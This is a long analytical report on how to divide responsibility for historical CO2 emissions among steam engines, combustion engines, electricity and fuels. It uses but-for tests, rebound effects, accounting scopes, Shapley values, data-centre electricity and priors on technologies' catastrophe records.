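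Tractors replaced horses more than they replaced steam, because steam traction engines weighed ten tons or more and could not work between rows of growing crops. Around 1915 American farmers used about a quarter of their harvested cropland to feed horses and mules. Without tractors, clearing land to grow more feed would have released part of the carbon saved by burning less diesel.

Our World in Data attributes about 45% of transport's carbon dioxide in 2018 to cars, buses and motorcycles, 29% to road freight and 12% to aviation. So the uses that were easiest to replace also emitted the most. Under the but-for test, combustion engines are responsible for nearly all the emissions from aviation, the smallest of these sources. For cars, they are responsible for the exhaust emissions minus what trams and power stations would have emitted instead.

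### Power stations

The two halves of the test conflict most for electricity. A factory steam engine drove its machines through overhead shafts and belts, which commonly wasted a third of the power. An engine that used 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour therefore burned about 7.5 pounds for each horsepower-hour that reached the machines. American power companies burned about 3 pounds per kilowatt-hour in 1920, which, after losses in the wires and the motor, comes to about 3 pounds per horsepower-hour of useful work. By 1950 that had fallen to little more than one pound.

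So if people had needed a fixed amount of work, power stations would have reduced emissions. The switch to electricity started slowly. In 1907 electricity was still a very small share of the energy that British industry used, according to Warde (2016), and public power stations burned only 4.9 million tons of coal in 1913.

But the amount of work was not fixed. Between 1920 and 1950 American power companies cut the coal they needed per kilowatt-hour by 60%, but they generated more than eight times as much electricity, and their total coal use more than doubled. Some of that power replaced factory engines and kerosene lamps, while some went to things people could hardly have done otherwise, such as smelting aluminium, cooling offices and running home refrigerators.

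If small engines and gas lamps had done all this work without a grid, emissions would have been higher, so electrification would count as having reduced them. If nobody had done the work at all, most of the 503 billion tonnes from power stations would not have been emitted. The true effect of electrification must lie between these two cases, and the available evidence does not show whether it raised or lowered emissions overall.

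Electrification also had a later benefit. Nuclear reactors, wind turbines and solar panels, along with older dams, now supply a good deal of the world's electricity, and without a grid they could have replaced very little coal. The test would therefore have given a worse result for electrification in 1970 than it is likely to give in 2070.

### Rebound

When a more efficient machine makes work cheaper, people use the machine more, which cancels part of the expected fuel saving. Economists call this the rebound effect, and Jevons's claim about steam engines and coal is an early case of it. Missemer (2012) notes that *The Coal Question* is now known mainly for laying the foundations of the idea.

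The size of the effect depends on how strongly people respond to price. If fuel costs $p$ and a machine's efficiency is $\eta$, the fuel for one unit of work costs $p/\eta$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which people increase their use of work when it becomes 1% cheaper. Then fuel use, $F$, follows

$$F = \frac{W}{\eta} \propto \eta^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

Suppose efficiency doubles. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, fuel use falls by 38% rather than the 50% an engineer would have expected, so rebound cancels nearly a quarter of the expected saving. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, fuel use rises by 41%. Economists call this increase backfire, and Jevons thought it had happened with coal.

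He also applied the argument to blast furnaces. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* quotes him saying that if a furnace needs less coal to make iron, the trade's profits will rise and draw in new capital. So rebound can't be a reason to blame engines in particular, because it applies to anything that burns fuel.

The British figures allow a rough test of backfire. Between 1870 and 1907, coal use per horsepower-hour fell from about 5 pounds to 2, while the economy about doubled. If steam power had grown only as fast as the economy, engines would have burned 20% less coal in 1907 than in 1870. With the same growth but no gain in efficiency, they would have burned twice as much as in 1870. On Kanefsky's horsepower figures, they burned about 1.9 times as much, so extra use cancelled about 90% of the saving.

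With Bottomley's higher figure for 1870, however, the increase is only 1.2 times and the rebound is about 30%. Whether the estimated rebound is close to backfire or ordinary and modest therefore depends on a dispute over the engines that factory inspectors missed. Neither estimate separates the effect of cheap power from the other reasons British industry used more of it.

Fix (2024), in *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox*, argues that the evidence for backfire, in which efficiency gains increase total fuel use, is overwhelming. Efficiency and fuel use have risen together in most industrial countries, but so have incomes and populations, and any of these could explain the increase in fuel use. Studies that try to isolate the effect of efficiency mostly find less than backfire. For home heating and car travel in rich countries, they often estimate that 10% to 30% of the expected savings are lost.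 A 2021 review by the energy economist Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded that the effect on the whole economy may cancel more than half of the expected savings, which is still short of backfire.

### Do new energy sources replace old ones?

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* (2024) that the world has never gone through an energy transition. It burns more coal today than it did in the age of steam, and more wood than it did before coal was widely used. He thinks this happened because energy sources depend on one another. In the early twentieth century, British mines used about as much timber for pit props each year as England had burned annually for fuel in the mid-eighteenth century. Cars were made with steel, which took coal to produce.

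If Fressoz is right, the but-for test should attribute more emissions to each technology than it produced directly. Without cars, steelworks would also have burned less coal, so $G$ is large. His examples of dependence are convincing, and they help correct the idea that oil simply replaced coal.

A new fuel can replace an old one in most of its uses while world consumption of both keeps rising. Diesel locomotives replaced coal-fired ones, ships switched from coal to oil, and millions of British homes switched from coal to gas. Coal use has still reached record levels, mostly because of power stations and steelworks in Asia, but it would presumably be higher if railways and ships had kept burning coal. Fressoz shows that replacement has not been enough to bring the totals down, not that it didn't happen, and the but-for test depends on how much of it did.

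### How far to trust the answers

Jevons's work shows how hard it is to reason about coal use over the long run. In 1865 he extended the growth of his own day and got 2.6 billion tons a year for Britain in 1961, when the country actually mined about 190 million. He was trying to show that such growth could not last, but nobody at the time could have said what would stop it.

Counterfactuals have the same weakness, and they cannot be checked against later years. Clark and Jacks say theirs become weaker the further they move from actual conditions, and they call their conclusion about a Europe without coal "no more than an interesting suggestion". The data are also sparse. Fouquet fills the gaps in the data on British coal output between 1800 and 1830 with straight lines between a few estimates.

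Invention is probably the worst problem, because social-saving estimates hold every other technology at the level it actually reached. Benoît Fourneyron built a practical water turbine in 1827, and without steam many more engineers would have worked on turbines, dams and, in time, batteries. This makes $S$ smaller than any estimate based on real waterwheels, and the error grows with every decade. It might be worth debating an estimate for 1830 to the nearest few per cent, but for 1930 even the sign can be in doubt, as it is for electricity.

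Without steam engines, nearly all the emissions from the coal they burned would have been avoided, whether or not water power could have replaced them. By Crafts's and von Tunzelmann's figures, steam engines caused few other emissions before about 1830, and Bottomley has not shown otherwise. Aircraft engines caused almost all of their own emissions, while petrol cars caused a good part of theirs, but not all. Because coal also fuelled hearths and furnaces, removing it would have avoided more carbon than removing any one machine that burned it.

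Better evidence could narrow the remaining uncertainty. Lists of engines in Lancashire and Yorkshire, like the one Bottomley made, would show how much work steam was doing where water power was good. Bottomley judged Yorkshire too large for one project because it would mean tracing tens of thousands of engines. For electricity, the best evidence would probably come from the American countryside. Only about one farm in ten had mains power in 1935, nearly all had it twenty years later, and the lines reached different counties at different times. Comparing the counties' total fuel use, including kerosene, firewood and coal for stoves, would show whether electricity had increased or reduced emissions.

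## Dividing emissions that several technologies caused together

Burning a tonne of power-station coal releases about 7,000 kilowatt-hours of heat and about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In a station that is 40% efficient, the heat boils water, and the steam drives a turbine to generate about 2,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Suppose the electricity goes to an aluminium smelter, which needs roughly 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of metal. The smelter makes about 200 kilograms, enough for one modern car, and sells the metal to a car factory.

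Estimating what would have happened without the turbine or the grid is one way to assign the 2.4 tonnes. Accountants take the tonnes as given and share them out, and they have at least four attribution rules for doing so:

| Rule | Who takes the 2.4 tonnes | Technology or fuel that takes the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Direct combustion | The power station's owner | Steam turbine |
| End use | The smelter's owner | Electricity |
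| Fuel producer | The mining company | Coal |
| Consumption | The person who buys the car | The car |

Governments mostly use the first rule. According to Bertolini, Duttilo and Lisi (2024), in *Accounting carbon emissions from electricity generation*, national inventories follow IPCC guidelines and record emissions where people burn the fuel. The end-use rule assigns power stations' emissions to their customers instead. Lamb et al. applied it to 2018 emissions from electricity and heat. This raised industry's share of global greenhouse gas emissions by about ten percentage points, to 35%, and the share of buildings from 6% to 17%.

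The fuel-producer rule comes from Heede. Consumption accounting assigns the aluminium's emissions to Norway if a German factory sells the car there. But Bertolini and colleagues cite a comparison of 110 countries that found mostly small differences between production and consumption totals.

Each rule counts every tonne once, so the choice between them can change which invention looks polluting but not the world total. For example, the consumption rule assigns a petrol car emissions from a coal-fired power station in addition to its own exhaust.

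### Counting the same tonne several times

Company emissions accounts count the same tonne more than once by design. The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, the standard that most large companies follow, sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, scope 2 is what its suppliers emit to provide its electricity and heat, and scope 3 is everything else along its supply chain and among its customers. Emissions from the tonne of coal therefore appear under scope 1 for the power station, scope 2 for the smelter, and scope 3 for both the car maker and the mining company. Together the four companies report 9.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide, although burning the coal released only 2.4. This does no harm as long as each company uses its figure to find emissions it could influence and nobody adds the figures together.

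People who compile safety records do add up the blame given to each technology. If the turbine and the grid each take the blame for a whole tonne, the same rule should apply to every steam-driven power station and the grid it feeds. Using the earlier estimate of 503 billion tonnes for power stations, the total for steam, combustion engines and electrification would rise from 942 billion to about 1,445 billion tonnes. That is 84% of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, instead of 55%. If the fuels also take their full share, the blame comes to about 1.8 times what people emitted. The count of harms would be wrong too, because someone asking how often general-purpose technologies do great damage would count the same warming twice.

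Su and colleagues avoid the but-for test, which climate scientists call the residual method, because the contributions it calculates don't add up to the total. They warn that it can bias the figures for regions with especially high or low emissions.

If the smelter in the example had no other supply, removing the coal, the turbine or the grid would have prevented all 2.4 tonnes of emissions, so the but-for test attributes all 2.4 tonnes to each of them. These figures correctly measure what removing each one would have avoided, but they can't be shares because they add up to 7.2 tonnes.

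### When the but-for test blames nobody

The but-for test can also fail in the opposite direction, by leaving nobody liable. In 1918 a steam locomotive started a fire in a Minnesota bog. The fire merged with others and burned the property of a man named Anderson, who sued the railway. If the other fires would have burned his land anyway, the railway is not liable under the but-for test. But whoever started the other fires could make the same argument, so nobody would be liable for Anderson's loss. In 1920 the state's supreme court upheld the verdict against the railway, accepting that a fire can be a substantial part of the cause even when other fires would have done the same damage.

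The American legal scholar Richard Wright gave the best-known account of why this is right in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, which lawyers shorten to NESS. To apply it:

1. List the conditions that were actually present.
2. Pick a set of them that was enough to bring about the harm.
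3. Take the suspected cause out of that set. If the remaining conditions would not have been enough, the suspect is a cause.

The locomotive's fire, the dry bog and the wind were together enough to burn the property, but the bog and the wind alone were not. The locomotive's fire is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so are the other fires. Wright also considered seven factories that each release one unit of waste into a stream, where five units are enough to do the damage. No factory passes the but-for test, because the other six would have done the damage without it. But each is a necessary part of some set of five that is enough to do the damage, so all seven are causes.

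Climate change has the same structure wherever a harm sets in at a threshold. On the earlier estimate, the machines released 942 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, other fossil fuel use and cement released 783 billion, and land use released about 775 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that a coral reef dies once the total passes 1,500 billion. Without the machines the total would still have reached 1,558 billion, and without either of the other two sources it would have been higher. Under the but-for test, then, none of the three sources caused the reef's death, even though their combined emissions killed it. Under Wright's test, all three are causes, because any two of them together pass the threshold and none passes it alone.

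Average temperature doesn't raise this problem, because every source adds something to it. The but-for test works well enough there, until someone brings up substitutes. Suppose the smelter had a standby contract with a second coal-fired station. The first station could then argue that its own coal made no difference. This argument fails under Wright's test, because the second station never burned its coal and so isn't among the actual conditions. The appeal judges in the Shell case used but-for reasoning when they pointed to rival suppliers. The rivals mattered there because the judges were deciding what an order to Shell would achieve. They matter much less in deciding who caused past emissions.

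Wright's test counts nearly everything as a cause. A single drive to the shops belongs to some set of emissions just large enough to pass the reef's threshold, so the driver counts as a cause of the reef's death. So do the oxygen in the air and the invention of the boiler. This is manageable in law because lawyers consider only wrongful conduct, then ask whether the wrongful part was a cause. A compiler of safety records has no such filter, since nobody thinks a turbine behaved wrongfully. The test also gives only a yes or no for each cause, so it can identify steam, electricity and coal as causes of the smelter's emissions, but it doesn't determine how to divide the 2.4 tonnes among them.

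### A Shapley example

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule in 1953 for sharing the winnings of players who cooperate in a game. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what they add, taken over every order in which the players could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \Big[ v(\text{those before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{those before } i) \Big]$$

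Here $n$ is the number of players and $v$ is the result that a group achieves without the others. For the smelter, the players are the coal, the turbine and the grid, and the result is the carbon dioxide emitted. Nothing is emitted until all three are present, so whichever joins last adds 2.4 tonnes and the other two add none. Each is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 0.8 tonnes, and the shares add up to the total emitted.

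An even split is unsurprising when every player is indispensable. The rule is more useful when some combinations emit a lot and others hardly anything. Take an economy that might have fossil fuel (F), steam power (S) and electricity (E). All the numbers here are invented, in whatever unit of emissions one likes:

| Technologies present | Emissions | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | Burn coal for heat |
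| F and S | 100 | Also run wasteful steam engines in every factory |
| F and E | 10 | Burn coal for heat, with no engine to turn a generator |
| F, S and E | 60 | Run factories from efficient central power stations |
| Any set without F | 0 | Burn no fossil fuel |

Three players can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | F adds | S adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, S, E | 10 | 90 | −40 |
| F, E, S | 10 | 50 | 0 |
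| S, F, E | 100 | 0 | −40 |
| S, E, F | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| E, F, S | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| E, S, F | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **41.7** | **31.7** | **−13.3** |

The averages sum to 60, apart from rounding. Fuel has the largest share, steam has a somewhat smaller one, and electricity has a negative share because it replaced engines that burned more coal for the same work.

That result assumes people want the same amount of work however cheap it is. Suppose instead that cheap power leads them to use three times as much, so that all three together emit 180. The shares become 81.7 for fuel, 71.7 for steam and 26.7 for electricity. Nothing about the grid's engineering has changed. Electricity affects emissions only when it joins after both fuel and steam, which happens in two of the six orders, so if $X$ is what the full set emits, its share is

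$$\phi_E = \frac{X - 100}{3}$$

The sign of electrification's share changes at $X = 100$, when people use two thirds more power than the factory engines supplied. The sign therefore depends on how much demand electrification induced, which the evidence on rebound and on American power stations leaves open. More careful averaging won't help a historian decide whether the real $X$ is above or below the real equivalent of 100.

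The but-for test applied to the same numbers gives quite different results:

| | But-for, full set 60 | Shapley, full set 60 | But-for, full set 180 | Shapley, full set 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 60 | 41.7 | 180 | 81.7 |
| Steam | 50 | 31.7 | 170 | 71.7 |
| Electricity | −40 | −13.3 | 80 | 26.7 |
| Sum | 70 | 60 | 430 | 180 |

In both cases, the two methods give electricity's effect on emissions the same direction but different sizes. In the second case, the but-for figures add up to more than twice the emissions being divided.

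The Shapley value gives the same weight to histories that couldn't have happened, such as a country building an electric grid before it has engines to turn the generators. If we counted only the real order, in which fuel came first, then steam, then electricity, the shares in the first case would be 10, 90 and −40, and steam would look far worse. That seems more faithful to history, but it puts all the blame for burning coal in engines on the engines, just because the coal came first. People who blame the fuels could reasonably call this an accident of dates.

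The list of players matters just as much. Someone who blames industrial growth could add customers as a fourth player, since emissions would be zero without their demand. If total emissions are 60, averaging over the 24 orders in which the four players can be added gives fuel 25, customers 25, steam 20 and electricity −10. Fuel's share has dropped by two fifths, though no fact about the economy has changed. One could also split fuel into coal and oil, or steam into engines and turbines. The mathematics guarantees a fair division among the chosen players, but people arguing over climate change mostly disagree about which players to include.

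### The electricity that AI uses

Data centres, whose servers run AI models and most other online services, are a current example of shared emissions. The International Energy Agency (IEA) put their electricity use at about 415 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) says the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* reports growth of 17% in 2025, which makes about 485. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), citing IEA figures, puts world demand in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours. Data centres therefore used about 1.7% of the world's electricity and accounted for roughly 8% of that year's growth in demand.

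In the IEA scenario that assumes governments keep to their stated policies, the figure reaches 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and facilities designed for AI account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency expects shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment to hold growth back. It also doubts that developers will build everything they have planned in places such as Northern Virginia and Texas.

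As with the smelter, who is assigned the emissions depends on the rule. Under direct combustion, data centres have almost none, apart from those of emergency diesel generators and some operators' on-site gas turbines. Under the end-use rule, they caused about 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, or a little over half a per cent of fossil emissions, assuming a world average of very roughly 0.44 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The fuel-producer rule assigns the emissions to gas and coal companies, and the consumption rule assigns them to the users, who may live on another continent.

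A large part of the 210 million comes from non-AI uses of data centres, such as email, video and banking, but the AI part is growing fastest. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the IEA expects emissions linked to data centres to rise by 70% by 2030. Since their electricity use will about double, this implies that emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by about 15%. The IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of American data centres' electricity by then, coal about half in Chinese AI data centres, and renewables about 70% in the European Union.

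### Average and marginal emission factors

The estimate of 210 million tonnes uses an average emission factor, which is a grid's total emissions divided by its total output. A marginal emission factor is the extra carbon dioxide emitted by supplying one more kilowatt-hour. The two can differ widely because wind farms and nuclear stations usually run as much as they can whatever the demand, while gas or coal plants raise or lower their output to match it.

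Take an invented grid that supplies 100 terawatt-hours, 40 from wind and 60 from coal at 0.85 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. It emits 51 million tonnes, so the average factor is 0.51. Data centres use 40 of the 100 terawatt-hours. If they shut down, the coal plants would burn less and the wind farms would carry on, so the marginal factor is 0.85. Now let the data centres also sign contracts for all the wind power, and count their emissions as zero on that basis. The same electricity gives very different results:

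| Method | Data centres (million tonnes) | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average factor for everyone | 20.4 | 30.6 | 51 |
| Marginal factor for everyone | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| Contracts for data centres, average factor for others | 0 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Contracts for data centres, residual mix for others | 0 | 51 | 51 |

Average factors add up to total emissions, but they poorly predict how much emissions change when someone builds a data centre. Marginal factors estimate that change but, like the but-for test, assign more than the total when everybody uses them. In the third row, the data centres claim all the wind power, but the other customers' average still includes it, so 20.4 million tonnes are assigned to nobody. The last row avoids this by giving the other customers a residual mix, the average of whatever electricity nobody has claimed, which on this grid is all coal.

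Real grids show the same gap between the two methods. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. On the average factors given earlier, it would cause about 39,000 tonnes of emissions in France and about 540,000 in Poland, almost fourteen times as much. If gas stations emitting 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour supplied the extra power in both countries, which is a plausible simplification, it would cause about 350,000 tonnes in either.

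The short-run marginal factor depends on which power plant raises its output to meet extra demand tonight, while the long-run factor depends on what companies build over ten years because the demand is there. By August 2026, according to TRT Haber, the IEA had counted plans for about 180 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity linked to American data centres, nearly as much gas capacity as the European Union has. Developers won't finish all of it, but if they finish much of it, the long-run marginal source for American AI is gas, whatever share of the average kilowatt-hour comes from wind. A developer who instead pays for a solar farm and batteries that nobody would otherwise have built can bring the long-run factor close to zero.

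### Rewriting the rules for purchased electricity

The GHG Protocol is revising how companies count emissions from the electricity they buy. Its 2015 scope 2 guidance requires two figures, as its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains. The location-based figure uses the average emission factor of the grid where the company operates. The market-based figure follows the company's contracts, so a firm can report zero if it buys enough certificates from wind and solar farms. At present the certificates only have to match its electricity use over the year, so a data centre can count midday solar power against the gas power it uses at night.

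In October 2025 the Protocol proposed two stricter conditions. Large companies would have to match their use hour by hour, and the clean electricity would have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller companies could still match by the year. The Protocol also proposed that, for power not covered by contract, companies use a residual mix instead of the grid average or, if no residual mix was available, a fossil factor. This would close the gap in the third row of the table.

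There were nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and most companies disliked the hourly rule. Only 22% of all respondents and 12% of businesses strongly favoured it, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents worried about paperwork and audits, and feared that companies would stop buying clean power if claiming it became too hard. Some also objected in principle, saying that the market-based figure records what a company paid for, so it needn't have any physical link to the electricity the company uses.

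In an open letter, the Clean Air Task Force (CATF 2026), an American group that supports the rules, agreed that they would make zero harder to reach and called this "a strength rather than a defect". Gavin McCormick, who runs the non-profit WattTime, prefers a third approach. He thinks companies should get recognition for paying for clean power where it displaces the most fossil fuel, even on a grid they don't use. This is marginal reasoning, and it suits a company with money to spend on clean power in a country where it has no data centre, such as Poland.

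The big AI companies have taken different sides in practice. Meta, America's largest corporate buyer of clean power, matches its total worldwide use over a year, as S&P Global's *Platts Energy Transition Highlights* (2026) reports, while Google aims for clean power at every hour. Google has an interest in the hourly rule succeeding, so its account should be read with some caution. Its *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* reports that buyers pay more for evening hours in the hourly certificate market Google helped to start in the eastern United States. Certificates that only have to match use over a year hide this evening shortage of clean power.

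In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based methods instead of one. The Protocol is also merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It had aimed to finish the scope 2 rules in 2027, but it now plans a consultation on the joint draft in the second quarter of 2027, with publication in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now but will require major users to disclose how well they match their electricity use hour by hour, according to the journalist Susan Wright (2026) in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*.

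The delay matters more than it would have a few years ago, because some companies now have to report the figures by law. California required large companies to report scopes 1 and 2 by 10 November 2026, after a federal appeals court let the rule stand one day before the deadline. Governance & Accountability Institute's *What Still Counts* (2026) reports that, by the court's count, about 82% of the companies in the S&P 500 share index already report them using the Protocol's methods.

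Until the new standard is ready, the Protocol advises companies that want to start early to publish three figures and never subtract one from another: physical emissions, market-based emissions, and the effect of their actions to cut emissions elsewhere. On the invented grid, the data centres would report physical emissions of 20.4 million tonnes and market-based emissions of zero. They would also report a saving of 34 million tonnes if their contracts got the wind farms built, or no saving if the wind farms would have been built anyway.

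## Which technologies' safety records look clean under each answer

Whether a technology's safety record looks clean depends on its share of the carbon dioxide and on how much harm is enough to spoil the record. Every useful technology has hurt somebody, so a safety record needs a threshold below which harms don't count. Writers on catastrophe have chosen very different thresholds, and climate change exceeds some but not others.

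### How bad a harm has to be

The strictest threshold is human extinction, or a collapse from which people never recover. Climate change hasn't caused either, and the available estimates of the chance that it will are low. Freitas-Groff uses Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's estimate of a one in two million chance per year that climate change has an "infinite impact", meaning the end of all human life or a collapse into great suffering without recovery. That comes to about 0.005% over a century. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance at about 0.1% over the next hundred years, twenty times as high. Freitas-Groff left out Ord's figures for man-made risks because they rest on intuition rather than data.

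At this threshold, the steam engine and every other technology have clean safety records, whether one blames machines, fuels or growth.

Thresholds for a global catastrophe are lower. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about events that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population and would not qualify. Climate change could hardly ever meet this threshold, because its deaths are spread over decades. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested a much lower threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars in losses.

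It is uncertain whether warming has passed that bar. It mostly adds to deaths from existing causes, so researchers can't count its toll directly. The biologist Colin Carlson wrote in 2024 that climate change had killed about four million people since 2000. He extended an old estimate of about 166,000 climate deaths a year from causes such as hunger, diarrhoea, malaria and floods, and that estimate leaves out a good deal. But cold still kills far more people than heat. A 2021 study led by the epidemiologist Qi Zhao found that between 2000 and 2019 cold deaths fell by more, as a share of all deaths, than heat deaths rose. Better heating and housing may explain part of the fall.

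In 2021, the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that warming would cause 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if it reached about 4.1°C, and about 9 million if it reached 2.4°C. So future emissions will largely determine whether warming causes more than ten million deaths.

William Nordhaus's 2016 climate model, whose damage estimates are at the low end, puts losses at about 2.1% of world income at 3°C of warming. Losses rise with the square of the temperature, so at 1.3°C they are about 0.4%. World income in 2023 was about $92 trillion in 2015 dollars, so the loss is roughly $370 billion a year. At that rate, total losses would reach ten trillion dollars in 27 years, but they will probably reach it sooner.

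The loosest threshold counts any large harm that lasts. Climate change clearly meets it, and so do several other harms. According to the World Health Organization, road accidents killed 1.19 million people in 2021. At that rate, deaths from cars and lorries pass the ten-million mark in under nine years, without counting any harm from their carbon dioxide. The three-masted sailing ship is another general-purpose technology linked to a large harm. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, includes the slave trade in the commerce that the ship made possible, and slavers forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships. Anyone who blames the slavers and not the ship should probably clear the steam engine too, since mill owners and railway companies chose to burn the coal.

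Dividing the harm among technologies before applying a threshold can also leave every technology below it. Suppose the threshold is ten million deaths and warming eventually kills 20 million people. Power stations have caused about 0.23°C of the roughly 1.3°C of warming so far, so they would be responsible for about 3.5 million of the deaths, and combustion engines for fewer. Every technology would then have a clean record, although together they had helped to cause a global catastrophe. It makes more sense to decide first whether the total harm crosses the threshold, and then which technologies to blame for it.

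### What each answer leaves on the three records

If climate change counts, steam, combustion engines and electricity have the safety records below. The figures use the earlier estimates of each machine's carbon dioxide emissions and the IPCC's central value for the warming those emissions cause.

| What is to blame | Steam | Combustion engines | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, with power stations under electricity | 0.05°C | 0.15°C | 0.23°C |
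| Machines, with steam turbines under steam | up to 0.27°C | 0.15°C | almost none |
| Fossil fuels | none | none | none |
| Industrial growth | none, unless steam caused the growth | none, with the same exception | none, with the same exception |

Anyone who blames the machines has to attribute 0.15°C of warming to combustion engines, but whether steam or electricity has the worse record depends on which one power stations are counted under. Bekar and colleagues give some support for counting the turbines under steam, since they treat the steam turbine as a separate technology that complemented the general-purpose technology of electricity. On that view, electricity could have a nearly clean record even among people who blame machines. But by the same argument, electricity would also lose credit for cheap power, which few economists would accept.

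Steam's 0.05°C of warming is a borderline case. If Carlson is right about the four million deaths, and deaths are proportional to warming, steam engines that burned their own coal account for about 150,000 deaths since 2000. Road accidents kill that many people in less than two months. Someone who blames the machines could therefore reasonably treat steam's record as clean and fault only combustion engines and electrification.

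"Clean" in the table means free of blame for warming. Blaming the fuel also clears the machines of blame for deaths from soot, because soot comes from coal too, but it doesn't clear cars of blame for the people they run over.

### Turning a record into a probability

Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method to turn a record of past inventions into a chance that the next one will be disastrous. It treats every technology in a class as having the same unknown probability $p$ of causing the harm in question. Before looking at the record, one needs a starting belief about $p$, which statisticians call a prior. He chose a distribution called Beta(0.5, 0.5):

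$$f(p) \propto p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$$

It allows every value between 0 and 1, and gives extra weight to values near the two ends. Its average is 50%. Now suppose that $k$ of $n$ technologies have a mark. The probability of any particular record with $k$ marks is $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. Multiplying that by the prior gives another Beta distribution, whose average is

$$\frac{k+0.5}{n+1}$$

The prior has the same effect as adding one technology to the list and counting it as half a failure. When $k$ is zero, the formula becomes $1/(2n+2)$, which his tables use.

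Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine causing something like extinction. None did, so $k$ was zero and his estimate depended entirely on how he counted the inventions. When he grouped them into distinct categories, the chance of extinction within ten years of a new one was 4.5%, which implies ten categories. When he counted each invention separately, it was 0.5%, which implies about 91 inventions. He also estimated how many past technologies would have alarmed him, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that do, and that number gave a 5.9% chance.

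He expects these figures to be too high. They start from a 50% chance of extinction and leave out everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. He suggests perhaps treating them as an upper bound.

He also calculated how high the true rate could be without making the clean record a one-in-a-hundred fluke. If each technology has a chance $r$ of causing extinction, the chance that all $n$ turn out clean is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that to 1% gives

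$$r = 1 - 0.01^{1/n}$$

For ten categories $r$ is 37%, so ten harmless categories are very weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. For 91 inventions $r$ is 5%.

Including a small risk of extinction from climate change would barely change these results. Counting all of Ord's 0.1% against one technology, as a thousandth of a mark, would raise the 4.5% by about 0.01 percentage points.

### Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list

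The same formula works for harms on the scale of climate change, where the record has at least one case. Applying it requires a list of general-purpose technologies. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's 2005 book lists 24, from the domestication of plants and animals to nanotechnology. The list includes the steam engine and the internet but not AI.

The percentages below are this report's own calculations, and neither Freitas-Groff nor the three economists proposed them. They estimate the chance that another technology of this kind would have harm as large as climate change on its safety record, not the chance of extinction.

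| What is to blame | Entries with a mark | Marks | Estimate | Estimate if farming is also marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | None | 0 | 2% | 10% |
| Industrial growth | Factory system, mass production | 2 | 10% | 18% |
| The machines | Steam engine, internal combustion engine, electricity | 3 | 14% | 22% |
| The machines and the vehicles they drive | The same three, plus railway, iron steamship, motor vehicle and aeroplane | 7 | 30% | 38% |

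Blaming fossil fuels leaves all 24 technologies clean, because fossil fuels aren't on the list. Growth isn't on the list either, and someone who thinks nobody invented growth would also get 2%. But the list includes the factory system and mass production, which are about as close to industrial growth as a technology can get.

Farming has its own column because clearing land and raising cattle have caused just over 0.5°C of warming by Ritchie's estimate, more than all the engines and power stations together. The domestication of plants and of animals are separate entries, so blaming farming adds two marks. This is awkward for people who blame fossil fuels and want general-purpose technologies to keep a clean record. They can say that the harm came from the number of farmers and not from farming itself, but people who blame growth use the same argument to defend engines.

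The true rate could be well above 2%. By Freitas-Groff's one-in-a-hundred test, a clean record for 24 technologies only rules out rates above 17%, so it can't exclude the 14% that follows from blaming the machines. The choice of prior also affects the estimate most when there are no marks. With a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ as equally likely, the formula becomes $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This nearly doubles the 2% to 3.8%, but raises the 14% and 30% by only about one point each.

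The length of the list matters much more. In his review of the book, titled *Economic Transformations*, Mokyr (2006) asks why the engine and the wheel qualify but the ball-bearing, the pulley and the lever do not. He thinks the screw complements almost any mechanical device, and doubts that "factory production" is a technique at all. If he is right about the factory system, one of the two marks for growth disappears.

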